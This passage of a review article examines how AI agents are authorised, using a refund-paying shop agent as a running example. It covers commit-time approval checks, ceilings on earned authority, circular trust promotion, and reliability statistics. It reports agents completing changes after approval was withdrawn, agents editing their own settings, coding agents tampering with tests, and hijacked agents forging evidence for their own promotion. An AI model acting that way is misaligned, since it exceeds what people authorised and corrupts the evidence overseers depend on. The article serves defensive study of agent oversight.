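The check and the action must form one indivisible operation. Otherwise the approval could disappear in between.

All the parts must also belong to the same justification. Suppose one supervisor approved a refund while the order record listed the parcel as lost. The record then changed to "delivered", and a second supervisor approved a goodwill refund on that basis but later withdrew the approval. A program that checked each part separately would find a live approval (the first) and an approval that matches the current record (the second), and would pay, even though no live approval covers a refund for a delivered parcel. Santos-Grueiro labels every part with the justification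 it came from, and he has a machine-checked proof that his rule rejects such mixtures as long as the people and services that issue approvals do so honestly.

Failures of this kind occur in real products. He collected 17 security advisories, all since fixed, for the agent products OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the product did something that the approval didn't cover. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after a change that should have ended it. For example, a user approved a script, and the product still ran it after someone had rewritten it. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so they don't show how common the fault is elsewhere.

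He also tested whether agents notice such changes themselves. Five models worked on 18 office-style tasks, with an instruction to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or altered a fact behind it. In some runs the agent received no signal, in others it received a notice, and in others it had a tool for looking up the current status. The table gives the runs in which the agent completed the task without authority:

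| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider's cyberattack filter blocked some requests. The first column partly reflects the study's design, since the agent couldn't see some of the changes and could hardly have avoided the mistake in those cases. But the ordinary reading tools could reveal 14 of the changes, and GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in 8 of those cases and Sonnet in 9. The status tool helped only when the agent used it, which GPT-5.6 Sol did after the change in 34 of 36 runs and Sonnet in 12.

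A notice works well for the three strongest models, but the shop can't always give its agent one in time. In LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, a person's approval leads straight to execution, so even the most attentive model has no turn in which to respond. Santos-Grueiro changed the facts between approval and execution in 23 runs, and LangChain carried out all 28 unauthorised changes. With his check added, none went through.

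Ordinary measures of success also miss the fault. On three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a standard test for agents, approval was withdrawn just before the first change. Four of the models made the change anyway in every run, and the test's official scorer gave them full marks.

Checking authorisation before an action is much less reliable than checking it at the moment the action takes effect. In scripted trials, a recheck shortly before the action let through 9 of 12 unauthorised changes, including every case in which something changed after the recheck. Making the check and the action a single indivisible step stopped all 12. That result is partly built into the test, because the service and the scoring program apply the same rule. The trials show that the mechanism enforces its policy, but they do not test whether the policy is right.

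An agent can continue its work after a check blocks one of its actions. In a coding trial, three models had permission to publish to a test server if they lost permission to publish to the live one. After the check blocked them from the live server, they published to the test server in 11 of 12 runs and stopped in the other.

The check would be harder to install if an outside company handled the shop's payments. In Santos-Grueiro's design for this case, the service that holds the approvals issues a reservation, and the service that carries out the action uses it up together with the payment. The reservation works only once and expires quickly, but until then it stays valid even if the approval is withdrawn. With a ten-second reservation, a payment could still go through up to about ten seconds after a supervisor withdraws her approval. The payment company must also agree to check reservations,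 and the shop can't force it to.

### A ceiling fixed beforehand, with authority that moves below it

Commit-time authorization applies an existing approval policy and doesn't determine how large a refund the agent should be able to pay this week. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026), also a single-author preprint, addresses that question with a design called ACCA, which combines a limit set in advance with authority that changes during operation.

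The person or organisation for whom the agent acts first declares an authority ceiling, the most the agent may ever do. What it may do at the moment, its effective authority, can never exceed the ceiling. Below that, it depends on evidence such as test results, and Shajari requires a piece of evidence e to pass two checks at time t:

e counts ⇔ Valid(e, t) ∧ Applicable(e, Xₜ)

Xₜ is the present state of the agent and its surroundings. Evidence is valid if it is genuine and hasn't expired, and applicable if present conditions are like those in which it was gathered. Suppose the shop tested its agent on ordinary weeks with about 40 refunds a day, but in the first week of January 400 people a day want to return gifts. The test report is still genuine, but it no longer applies, so ACCA would stop counting it. The shop's policy might then lower the limit for unsupervised refunds from 100 euros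 to 20. When the rush ends, the report applies again and the limit can return to 100.

The same reasoning applies when an agent changes. If it rewrites its own instructions or memory, earlier tests are still a valid record of the old version but may not apply to the new one.

This rule also detects slow declines, which TRAP misses, because ACCA compares present conditions with a stated limit, however gradually they crossed it. Unlike Metere, Shajari allows authority to rise again while the agent is running, but never above the ceiling.

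An agent's authority can change after an action is approved but before it runs. To catch this, ACCA numbers each state of the agent's effective authority. The number, which Shajari calls an epoch, increases by one whenever that authority grows or shrinks, and every approved action carries the epoch under which it was approved. In his example, a trading agent gets approval for an order under epoch 41, and the order waits in a queue. New evidence then reduces the agent's trading limit, and the epoch becomes 42. The program that takes the order from the queue rejects it because it still carries epoch 41. The order needs a fresh approval under the new limit, even though nobody has edited a policy or revoked a permission.

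Comparing two numbers is simple but crude, because the prototype keeps one epoch for everything an agent may do. If the shop's system lowered the refund limit, it would also void approved emails waiting in the queue. An approval for one order can also lapse while the agent's general authority stays the same, and comparing epochs would not detect this. Shajari describes a second version number for such cases but has not implemented it.

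His tests cover one domain, simulated trading. In the main scenario, the ceiling allows orders of up to 30,000 dollars and current policy allows 10,000. The market then enters a state that the earlier evaluation didn't cover. The current limit falls to 1,000 dollars, the agent loses the right to trade live, and the epoch goes from 1 to 2. When the market returns to normal, the agent regains its authority under epoch 3. In another test, an action approved under epoch 1 arrives after the change, and the gateway rejects it before it reaches the simulated broker. As a control, he also changes the colour theme of a dashboard, which has no effect on the agent's authority.

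Given the same evidence, two policies also set different limits. A cautious one set the limit at 1,000 dollars and allowed no live trading, while a bolder one set it at 5,000 and kept live trading. The agent's authority therefore depends on the policy as well as the evidence. ACCA leaves people to choose the ceiling and to decide how much risk a given amount of evidence justifies. The tests confirm that the program follows its rules in cases its author wrote, but they don't show that it would have prevented any losses. Shajari claims only to offer evidence about one implementation.

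The basic idea is thirty years old. *Security for Mobile Agents* (Farmer, Guttman and Swarup, 1996) considers programs that carry their data from one computer to another. A malicious host could alter that data so that a harmless program would harm the next host. The paper proposes state appraisal, in which a function attached to the program examines its data on arrival and calculates the most permissions it should have in that state. If the data show signs of tampering, the function returns fewer permissions or none. The host then decides which of the returned permissions to grant. The program's permissions therefore depend on its current state, within a limit its author defined in advance. The function can detect only tampering that its author knows how to describe. Describing tampering is feasible for a list of flight prices, but much harder for a transcript of customers' emails.

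### Delay, effort and harmful sequences

The computation needed to check every action takes little time. Santos-Grueiro's program took less than a millisecond longer on average than a simpler check of the same approvals, in a process of about 50 milliseconds. Shajari reports that recalculating an agent's authority takes a few millionths of a second, but he left out networks, databases and storage, and he didn't time the trading system.

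Simultaneous changes to the same record cause more trouble than computation does. In one of Santos-Grueiro's trials, 16 programs tried to change one record at once, each with an approval tied to the record's current version. The first change created a new version, so the other 15 failed. The shop would rarely have this problem, because two refunds seldom concern the same order. A warehouse where many agents update one stock count would need approvals tied to something narrower than the whole record.

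Writing the policies takes more work, because someone has to list every fact on which an approval depends. If the shop leaves out the parcel's status, the check will pass refunds for delivered parcels. If it ties approvals to the entire order record, a corrected spelling in the customer's address will block a proper refund. Santos-Grueiro saw this happen when he changed a field that the agents had never read. ACCA requires still more work, since each test result needs a statement of the conditions in which it applies, and the system won't react to a change that nobody listed.

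Parkinson and colleagues point out that GitHub and Amazon's cloud service already sort permissions into classes such as read, write and administer, which an owner could use as a first set of weights. An operator can also begin with the few actions that are both irreversible and costly. For the shop, these are refunds and emails, and writing a policy for two kinds of action is manageable.

The hardest objection is that actions permitted individually can cause harm together. A fraudster who invents 50 orders can request a refund of 100 euros for each, and every request may pass all the checks described so far. Surapani and colleagues call the missing control an aggregation bound, a limit on what many permitted actions may add up to, and name its absence as one of the two main gaps in current systems.

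Two approaches partly address this problem. The scheme of Parkinson and colleagues tracks what a session has already read, so an agent can't assemble a forbidden combination through a series of small requests. Splitting a large request into small ones also never reduces the amount counted against the limit. Commit-time authorization catches sequences in which one step undermines the next. In one of the LangChain trials, all five models submitted two changes that a person had approved against the same version of a record. The first change made the second approval obsolete, and the check stopped the second change each time.

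Neither reply deals with the 50 refunds, which involve no forbidden combination beyond the agent's normal work and don't affect one another. The shop can have the payment service keep a running total of refunds and refer anything above a limit, say 2,000 euros a day, to a person. That caps what the fraudster can take each day, but it also delays honest customers once the limit is reached. A total is easy to keep for money but much harder to define for information, where ten harmless answers to ten different emails may together reveal what the shop would never have disclosed in one.

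## Who may raise an agent's trust, and on whose evidence

A shop that authorises every refund separately must still eventually decide whether to raise the agent's 100-euro limit or stop reviewing its emails. Metere would never let an agent's trust level rise during a session, because he thinks raising it then brings back the bootstrap problem. Other systems grant agents more privileges when they do good work. Both approaches require evidence before raising an agent's trust level, but they differ on whether an agent that is already running can provide useful evidence.

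### The circularity argument

Metere gives his objection in a single sentence. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026), which defends earned authority, explains the worry that if an agent can manufacture the evidence of its own competence, rewarding competence with authority looks like "a privilege-escalation channel by construction". In security, privilege escalation means gaining powers that nobody meant to grant.

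The argument has four premises:

1. Raising an agent's trust level takes evidence that it will behave well and a decision based on that evidence.
2. While the agent is running, the evidence consists of its own outputs, logs and requests.
3. Hostile text or an error may already have shaped them.
4. Evidence that a faulty agent could equally have produced is no reason to trust the agent more.

If all four are true, no operator can justify promoting an agent while it runs.

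The third premise holds for any agent that reads strangers' emails. The fourth also holds, because if an honest refund agent and a hijacked one would write the same log, the shop can't use the log to tell which one it has. The weak premise is that the evidence comes from the agent. An agent's conduct is its own, just as a student's exam answers are her own, but somebody else can record and assess it.

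An agent could influence its promotion by producing the evidence, writing the setting or score that determines its trust level, or persuading whoever decides. How much of the argument holds depends on which of these the agent can do.

| Premise | The agent produces the evidence | The agent can write its own level | The agent persuades the decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| A promotion takes evidence and a decision | True | False, because the level can change without either | True, but the decision may follow the agent's account |
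| The evidence comes from the agent | True of its own log, false of the bank's records | Makes no difference | True if the decider sees only what the agent sends |
| Hostile text or an error may have shaped it | True | True, and either could prompt the change | True, and either could shape the request |
| Such evidence can't justify more trust | True unless someone else can check it | Makes no difference | True unless the decider checks it |

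An agent that can change its own trust level is a worse problem than a circular argument, because it can raise that level without evidence. Even excellent evidence does not protect the shop until the shop has secured the trust setting.

### How an agent can influence its promotion

When the refund agent logs a payment of 40 euros to Anna for a lost parcel, the bank can confirm the payment, but the only evidence of the loss may be a customer's email. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for agents that change after deployment, keeps its records separate from permissions. Evidence "explains a decision but never grants authority", so a thousand logged refunds would not raise the agent's level by themselves. This separation doesn't ensure that the log is accurate, and the design doesn't claim that its local records are tamper-proof.

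The agent can also influence which cases enter its record. If it passes every difficult request to a person and keeps only the easy refunds, its low error rate will be misleading, even if every entry in the record is accurate.

Agents have been able to change their own settings in real products. GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding agent, could modify its project's settings without the user's approval, according to Wiz's page on the flaw, CVE-2025-53773. The flaw became public in August 2025, and GCVE, a vulnerability database, lists Microsoft's patch for it.

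The design of many agents makes such settings hard to protect. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) examines agents that people install on their own computers, such as OpenClaw, Nanobot and PicoClaw. Every internal stage of these agents has all the user's privileges, so if the user can edit the file that holds the trust level, nothing inside the agent reliably prevents it from doing the same. The thresholds that mosiddi published for Microsoft's toolkit in April 2026 would have explicitly allowed an agent with a high enough score to modify policies.

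An agent can persuade a person to approve its request without having access to any setting. In Metere's design, a request for an irreversible action contains the operation, its arguments and the agent's reasoning. The model can't write the decision itself, and in that sense Metere is right that nobody can manufacture approval from its output. But a person who reads "the parcel is lost and the customer is desperate" may approve the action because of it. Metere's policy broker avoids this problem because its rules use only the operation and its arguments.

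The danger is greater when another model decides whether to promote an agent. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) requires ordinary infrastructure, never a model, to make authorisation decisions, because "if the model gates access, a hijacked model grants access." In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, orchestrators acted on a risky response in 72.0 percent of cases on average, even though another subagent had contradicted it. Proving the subagents' identities made the risky one more credible, while hiding identity cues helped most consistently. These orchestrators were choosing between answers, not deciding promotions, so the 72 percent figure is not an estimate of wrongful promotions. But a model in charge of promotions would also have to judge text from agents, and it could not determine which text to believe from a verified name.

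*L3M* (2026), a runtime for agents that extend themselves, does not let the model decide what it is allowed to do. Every call must carry a token that authorizes it, and the agent can't forge tokens. If a coding agent reads in a project file that it is allowed to publish to the main branch, it might try, but the attempt will fail without the right token. Hostile text can change what the model attempts but not its permissions. The person who issues the first tokens can still be persuaded to grant too much authority.

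### What the proposed rules close

Designers of earned trust have seen the problem, and three of their rules address it directly.

Weber and Taneja state that "the agent cannot promote itself", because every promotion needs a recorded authorisation from a person. This rule protects the trust setting only if the agent can't write the authorisation record, and they don't describe how to keep the agent from writing it.

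How often reviewers correct an agent is better evidence than the agent's own account, but reviewers can correct only the answers they see. The system generates several answers to each request, a scoring program ranks them, and the reviewer sees only the top one. The scoring program may be a language model that an answer's wording can mislead, although it can't raise the agent's trust level on its own.

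A more serious weakness arises when the reviewer relies on the agent's summary. If the draft reads "parcel lost, pay Anna 40 euros" and the reviewer checks only the amount and the tone, she won't correct a loss the agent invented. The correction rate then stays low because she accepted the agent's own account. Her review is independent evidence about the loss only if she looks up the parcel herself.

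In *The Agentic Company OS*, Larsen and Moghaddam (2026) propose that a company keep its working knowledge, policies and skills as text files in one repository, which records every change and is open to both people and agents to read and edit. Each skill's file has a trust level in its header. At "shadow" the agent only drafts actions, at "assist" a person approves each one, at "autonomous-sampled" a person checks a sample afterwards, and at "full" the agent acts freely and people audit the results later. No language-model agent may change the trust level. An ordinary program may lower it after a severe decline, but only a person may raise it.

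When an action runs, ordinary code outside the model checks the agent's trust level, which it reads from a fixed, verified version of the repository and not from the files that agents are editing. This protects the setting well if nobody can bypass the commit gate, the program that accepts or refuses changes to the repository. Larsen and Moghaddam also want signed changes and protected branches, because without them nobody can rely on the history to show who raised a level.

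The paper's rule on who may raise an agent's trust level does much less to protect the evidence used in that decision. Agents compile outside material, including emails, into shared files that every agent reads. One hostile email can therefore mislead many agents for as long as its summary stays in those files. A person deciding on a promotion may consult the same summaries. The paper leaves open how an agent's results should affect its trust level, apart from the automatic reduction after a severe decline.

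Larsen and Moghaddam's design also lets agents revise a skill's instructions in light of past results, and only the trust field is off limits. The paper gives no rule that lowers the trust level after an edit, so a returns skill could reach "full" with one set of instructions and keep that level after an agent rewrote them. Larsen and Moghaddam warn of "loop laundering", in which a poisoned result steers such a revision. Metere's signature covers the text and the level together, so a changed skill needs verification again. Shajari suggests keeping a changed agent in quarantine until the system has recalculated its authority. Larsen and Moghaddam's design needs a similar safeguard. Their position paper reports no deployment or test, so nobody yet knows how well the write rule works in practice.

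Shajari's rule is that the evidence for a promotion should come from, or at least agree with, sources that the agent doesn't govern, such as protected logs, records from simulated trading, hidden tests and human review. The agent may ask for more authority, but it has no say in whether the evidence is good enough and can't authorise its own promotion. Shajari calls this independence, and it doesn't require the sources to sit on a separate machine or in a separate organisation.

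He also defines the changes that need this evidence broadly enough to catch disguised promotions. Write Q(A) for the set of all requests that an authority A would allow. The promotion policy applies whenever

Q(A_new) \ Q(A_old) ≠ ∅

which means that the new authority allows at least one request that the old one didn't. Suppose the shop lowers the agent's refund limit from 100 euros to 50 and at the same time lets it issue vouchers without approval. This may look like a restriction, but the agent can now issue vouchers alone, so the change needs evidence about vouchers. Meeting the promotion policy is necessary but not sufficient, since other conditions can still keep the authority where it is.

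The protection depends on the quality of the sources. Shajari acknowledges that shared infrastructure, administrators or data can undermine the separation between nominally separate sources, and he doesn't claim that his system resists forged, suppressed or delayed evidence. His design also assumes, rather than ensures, that the agent can't alter the policy or the enforcement points. His tests don't include gradual promotion from a low starting point.

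Evidence that the agent can't influence may still not be enough for the shop, because the customer may control it. A fraudster who gets a refund for a parcel that arrived will not complain, so a lack of complaints doesn't show that the refund was correct. The carrier's delivery record is better evidence because normally neither the agent nor the customer writes it.

| Rule | Evidence | Setting | Persuasion |
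|---|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot promote itself (Weber and Taneja) | Open where reviewers rely on the agent's account | Open unless the operator protects the authorisation record | Open, since a person decides |
| Trust fields accept no writes from agents (Larsen and Moghaddam) | Open | Closed while the commit gate holds, though the skill's text can change | Open, since a person decides |
| Evidence must come from sources the agent doesn't govern (Shajari) | Closed if the sources are sound | Closed only by assumption | Narrower, since the agent's request carries no weight, but reviewers can still be misled |

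The three rules complement one another, and an organization could adopt them all. The agent would then be unable to change its own trust setting or influence most of the evidence behind it. The remaining weakness would be that the agent might persuade a person to raise its trust level.

### Letting the evidence fail under a ceiling

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* instead assumes that a hijacked agent may forge all the evidence for its promotion. Since the agent cannot raise its authority ceiling, forged evidence can lift it no higher than that ceiling. Evidence is used to judge how likely the agent is to misuse its authority, and the ceiling limits what it could do if that judgement is wrong. This limit holds even if an attacker defeats the evidence rule, though Shajari notes that the proof assumes every action passes through the enforcement point.

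The reply refutes the claim that earned authority has no limit, but it makes safety depend mostly on where the ceiling is set. If the shop's ceiling allows any number of unsupervised refunds of up to 100 euros each, the shop must be able to afford the loss when a hijacked agent reaches it. If it can't, the ceiling is too high, however much evidence the shop requires before raising an agent's trust. Raising trust slowly still makes the loss less likely, because most agents are not hijacked and a person may notice the ones that are.

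The owner may also not know how much the ceiling allows. If an agent may run arbitrary commands, no general method can determine everything those commands could do, and the owner can't see the inner workings of outside services. Letting earned authority expire doesn't reduce the worst case, because the agent can earn it again by behaving the same way.

### The regress before deployment

Metere instead proposes setting the trust level before the session, when the agent has not yet done anything that could serve as evidence. The organization then relies on the holder of a signing key, a CI pipeline and the people who wrote the tests, and it needs a reason to trust each of them too.

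Metere's threat model leaves out stolen keys and compromised runtimes, and he doesn't rely on special hardware to prevent either. A thief with the key could give a malicious skill any trust level that the key's owner may attest, and the skill would pass all seven of Metere's loading steps. Even without a stolen key, something untrustworthy can carry a valid signature, as the TanStack attack showed.

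A person is usually at the bottom of the chain. *L3M* acknowledges that its runtime enforces the permissions a person chose but can't make the choice a good one. If that person lets one agent read a project's source code and contact any host on the internet, the runtime will let the agent send the code anywhere. *L3M*'s guarantees also concern individual checks, and the paper argues but doesn't prove that they hold together in the complete runtime.

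Agents are now at work inside this chain too, writing Philipp's proof checkers and, by Hua's account, sometimes tampering with tests. Suppose the shop uses a second agent, a coding agent, to maintain the returns skill and the pipeline that verifies it. All three forms of influence reappear before the refund agent has started:

- The coding agent can write tests so easy that the skill is bound to pass.
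- If it may merge changes to the pipeline's configuration, it can change the rule that assigns the TESTED level.
- If another model reviews its changes, the description it attaches may win that model over.

Another agent would then have in effect chosen the refund agent's starting level, which would be signed and frozen for the session. This would comply with Metere's rule that all levels must be set before the runtime reads outside input. None of his twelve guidelines restricts who may write the pipeline or its tests.

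Offline verification still has advantages. A company can keep its signing key on a separate device, reserve the pipeline's configuration for named employees and have one team write the skill and another the tests. Guarding a few things that rarely change is easier than judging hundreds of new log entries every day. Metere's comparison of the log with the world is also hard to influence by argument, because a program compares two collections and nobody grades the agent's explanations. Two operators who run the same test with the same policy should get the same verdict, although that verdict covers little.

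### Influence and timing

A promotion is circular when the agent, or someone acting through it, could have shaped the evidence or the decision without anyone else being able to tell. The circularity argument therefore rules out some promotions before deployment, but not all promotions at runtime.

Timing still matters in practice, because a running agent has more ways to influence its trust level. Its transcript contains text from strangers, its tools and credentials may give it access to the log or the settings, and it exchanges messages with the people who approve its work. An agent that has not started has none of these, although other agents may have worked on its skills and tests. Metere's freeze is a sensible default for an operator who can't tell which of these a running agent could use.

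Suppose the shop is considering letting its refund agent pay up to 100 euros without approval. An employee draws 200 of last quarter's refunds at random from the bank's records. She compares each with the order database and the carrier's tracking data, using an account the agent can't write to, and doesn't read the agent's explanations. The owner looks at her results and changes the level on a machine the agent can't access. The agent then restarts with an empty transcript. The promotion isn't circular, because although the evidence was about the agent's conduct, the agent didn't choose the sample, write the records or argue for the result. The shop is still trusting the bank, the carrier and the employee without proof, and the procedure doesn't settle whether 200 refunds are enough.

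A decision to raise an agent's trust is circular when the evidence comes only from that agent. Suppose an agent reports that it has handled 1,200 refunds without an error and that waiting for approvals is upsetting customers, and attaches its own log. A supervising model finds the log consistent with the message and raises the agent's score. The log would look the same if a fraudster's emails had been steering the agent all month, because the agent would have recorded every invented loss as genuine.

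Moving this second promotion to the night would not fix it, because the evidence would still be a log that the agent wrote itself. A pipeline could read that log and sign a higher level into the manifest before the first customer writes, and the level would then stay fixed all day, as Metere requires.

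## Whether past evidence predicts later behaviour

If an employee checks 200 randomly chosen refunds issued by a shop's agent and finds no mistakes, that is evidence that the agent is reliable. But the shop needs to predict how the agent will handle thousands more. Operators who decide how much to trust an agent before deployment have the same problem, because a test suite is also only a sample of what the agent might do. How well either sample predicts later behaviour depends on its size and on how closely later work resembles it.

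### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the agent gets each refund wrong with the same unknown probability p, and one mistake makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance that n refunds in a row are all correct is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p were high, a long clean record would be surprising. By the usual convention, a clean record rules out every value of p that would produce it less than 5 percent of the time. The largest value that survives satisfies

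(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives these results for the refund agent, which pays 40 refunds a day:

| Refunds checked, all correct | Upper bound on the error rate | Wrong refunds a year at that rate | Days needed to collect the record |
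|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 219 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 44 | 25 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 or 2 | 750 |

The sample of 200 is therefore compatible with 219 wrong refunds a year, which could cost the shop almost 22,000 euros. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, the shop would need two years of refunds without a mistake. The agent completes 30,000 actions of all kinds in only 125 days, but 25,000 of them are emails, which are weak evidence of how it handles refunds.

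An error in the record raises the bound. With one error in n trials, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and with two it becomes 6.3. One wrong refund in 1,000 raises the bound from 0.3 to 0.47 percent.

By this measure, some rules seem to promote agents too soon. Microsoft's toolkit can raise an agent's score from 500 to 900 after 80 positive signals, but 80 successes without a failure are still consistent with an error rate of nearly 4 percent. The Cloud Security Alliance's four weeks as a Junior would give the shop 1,120 supervised refunds. If every refund was correct, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 0.27 percent.

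### Very low failure rates

Engineers of aircraft software ran into these limits decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing, which is more than a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for the first failure to 114 years.

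They also found that the testing time may shrink to something practical in one case, when a system handles few inputs and testers can run each one quickly. A system with one input a day and tests lasting a tenth of a second would need about 1.3 years of testing. The refund agent also handles few inputs, since it decides only 40 refunds a day, and the shop could run many copies of it on invented requests.

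However, Butler and Finelli point out that a tester must also check whether each answer is correct, which often takes much longer than producing it. Suppose the shop pays 14,600 refunds a year through the agent and will accept a 1 percent chance that any of them is wrong. The agent's error rate must then be below about 1 in 1.46 million. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 4.4 million tests without an error. A person who checked each result in 30 seconds would need about 36,500 hours.

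A program could do the checking instead, but then the shop would depend on that program. Looking back on two decades of such testing in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) write that cheap computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt, they say, is now whether the test equipment and the program that judges the answers can be trusted. Metere's comparison of the log with the world can quickly process millions of cases, but it would pass every one in which the agent paid 90 euros for an approved refund of 40.

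In their original paper, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask what a clean record implies about the next failure. They assume a constant failure rate and an observer who knows nothing about it beforehand. After a time t₀ without failures, the chance of a further time t without failures is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 25 clean days, the refund agent has an even chance of another 25 and about a 9 percent chance of another 250. Any greater confidence has to come from something other than the clean record. In one of their examples, an observer wants software that has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand. To conclude from the test that the software meets this requirement, she must essentially believe that it does before she starts.

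Fixing mistakes as they appear helps less and less over time. Littlewood and Strigini analysed the test record of a command and control system whose developers fixed faults as they found them. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the average time the software could then be expected to run before failing. After 130 failures, the ratio had risen to about 70. Frequent faults show up early, so later fixes remove rarer ones. A shop that rewrites its agent's instructions after every wrong refund should likewise expect later rewrites to help less.

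They argue that the highest level of reliability that can be shown for software depends on the system and on the evidence its developers can collect. In 2011, they objected to readers who had attributed to them a fixed limit for all software.

### Combining tests with a work record

Tests and working records can support each other. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) show how with the example of self-driving vehicles. A company has some confidence in a new vehicle from reviews and tests, so it allows a little driving, then more if nothing goes wrong. The researchers calculate how much more driving the record justifies.

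They start with the operator's prior confidence P that the system has no fault of the relevant kind at all. A faultless system will never cause a mishap. A faulty one has some unknown probability of a mishap on each occasion, and the method assumes the most pessimistic value. Let x be the chance that a faulty system would have got through the past period cleanly, and let the future period be k times as long as the past one. The chance of no mishap in the future period is then

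(P + (1 − P)x¹⁺ᵏ) / (P + (1 − P)x)

The formula gives its lowest value at an intermediate x, because a fault that causes frequent mishaps would probably have caused one already, and a fault that causes them very rarely is unlikely to cause one soon. If P is 0.82 and the two periods are equally long, the lowest value is 0.95, when x is about 0.48.

Bishop and colleagues call the amount of future operation that a record supports its confidence horizon. Their results give the following horizons for a shop that has seen 1,000 clean refunds and wants to be 95 percent confident of no wrong refund:

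| Prior confidence that the agent has no such fault | Further refunds covered |
|---|---|
| 7% | 40 |
| 50% | 200 |
| 82% | 1,000 |
| 92% | 5,000 |

Evidence from before deployment greatly affects how much further work an agent's record justifies. The same 1,000 refunds justify one more day of work for an agent that the shop had little reason to trust beforehand, and about four months for one it had good reason to trust.

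The horizon is measured in refunds rather than days, so if the shop ran ten copies of the agent, they would use up 5,000 refunds in less than two weeks. Bishop and colleagues found the same effect in a fleet that grows at a constant rate. A record that would cover five times the past period with a fixed fleet covers only 1.45 times that period with the growing one. A promotion rule that requires only a number of weeks does not account for how many actions the agent will take afterwards.

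The difficulty is justifying the prior confidence. The reputation of a skill's author is one possible source. If an author's previous n products all succeeded and the shop started with no opinion, Littlewood and Strigini put the expected chance of success for the next one at

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

Ten sound skills would give 11/12, or 92 percent, which looks like enough for the last row of the table. But the formula assumes that the new skill resembles the old ones, and the shop would also have to know that those ten were faultless, which their clean records can't establish.

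Prior confidence that a language model will never misjudge a refund should be close to zero. Bishop and colleagues say much the same about machine-learning systems that control vehicles on public roads. They consider high prior confidence plausible for simple safety monitors that watch a vehicle in a restricted place, such as a mine. The shop's payment tool, which rejects anything above 100 euros, is comparable to these monitors. A developer can examine that rule in an hour, so a clean record can quickly justify relying on it.

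An operator who can't believe a system is faultless may instead start out confident that its failure rate is very low. But if the shop assumes a rate of at most 1 in 1,000, the pessimistic calculation never predicts a lower rate, even after a billion refunds without a failure. The shop would need other evidence, such as more extensive simulated tests, to justify a lower starting value.

The method also breaks down after a single mishap, because confidence then drops to zero. Bishop and colleagues think this is reasonable for accidents that should never occur early in a vehicle's life. It would also be reasonable if an agent made a payment of 5,000 euros through a tool limited to 100. For ordinary misjudgements, which the shop expects now and then, an estimated error rate is more useful.

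The talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022) rejects such arguments, whether they rest on test driving alone or start, like the method of Bishop and colleagues, from the belief that the system is probably perfect. It objects that both kinds expose other road users to undue risk. As a potentially better alternative, it proposes extending operation based on a safety case, a structured argument for why the system is safe, rather than on vehicle testing. The objection has less force for the refund agent, whose mistakes mostly cost the shop its own money, but it applies fully to an agent that handles strangers' medical records.

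### Agents and tasks that change

All these calculations assume that future trials will be like past ones. Bishop and colleagues state that this requires both the vehicle and the way people use it to stay the same. They expect this condition to hold in mines and factories but not for consumer vehicles that receive frequent upgrades.

Agents resemble the consumer vehicles because a model provider may replace the model and the shop may reword the instructions. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that nothing limits how much worse it can make the software. If the provider released a new model every month and the shop restarted its count each time, no version would complete more than about 1,200 refunds, and the bound could not fall below 0.25 percent.

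Evidence from before deployment goes out of date in the same way. Metere deliberately made his schema independent of any particular model, and none of the five mandatory fields in his manifest specifies a model. A skill that reached TESTED with one model would therefore keep that level when the operator switched to another, even though the tests had examined the skill and the first model together. The Run Plan in *WebAgents* avoids this problem by fixing the model as well as the package.

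An agent's work record is just as easy to carry over by mistake, because the agent keeps its name and credentials after an update. Shajari argues that an agent shouldn't keep its authority after a relevant change just because its identity is the same. This matters most for agents that learn as they work, since they change without a new release.

Discarding the old record after every change would waste good evidence. Bishop and colleagues suggest that an operator may count that record if the operator can convincingly show that the change did not reduce safety. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes later work that makes this argument mathematically for cases with little data from after the change. The shop could gather some of the evidence by running the new version on last month's 1,200 requests, without making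 any payments, and having an employee examine every decision that differs from the old version's. This would catch many regressions, but not mistakes on requests that last month's customers didn't make.

Past evidence may not predict how an agent handles new kinds of request, even if the agent stays the same. *CUBICS* (2026), on safety-relevant machine-learning components, estimates a separate failure probability for each type of situation. Suppose that 950 of the shop's 1,000 clean refunds were for lost parcels and 50 were for returned gifts. The overall bound is 0.3 percent, but the bound for gifts alone is about 6 percent. With 400 gift returns a day in the January rush, that would allow up to 24 wrong refunds a day. Separate estimates avoid overstating the evidence for gift returns, but each needs enough cases of its own.

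### Attackers, and software that waits

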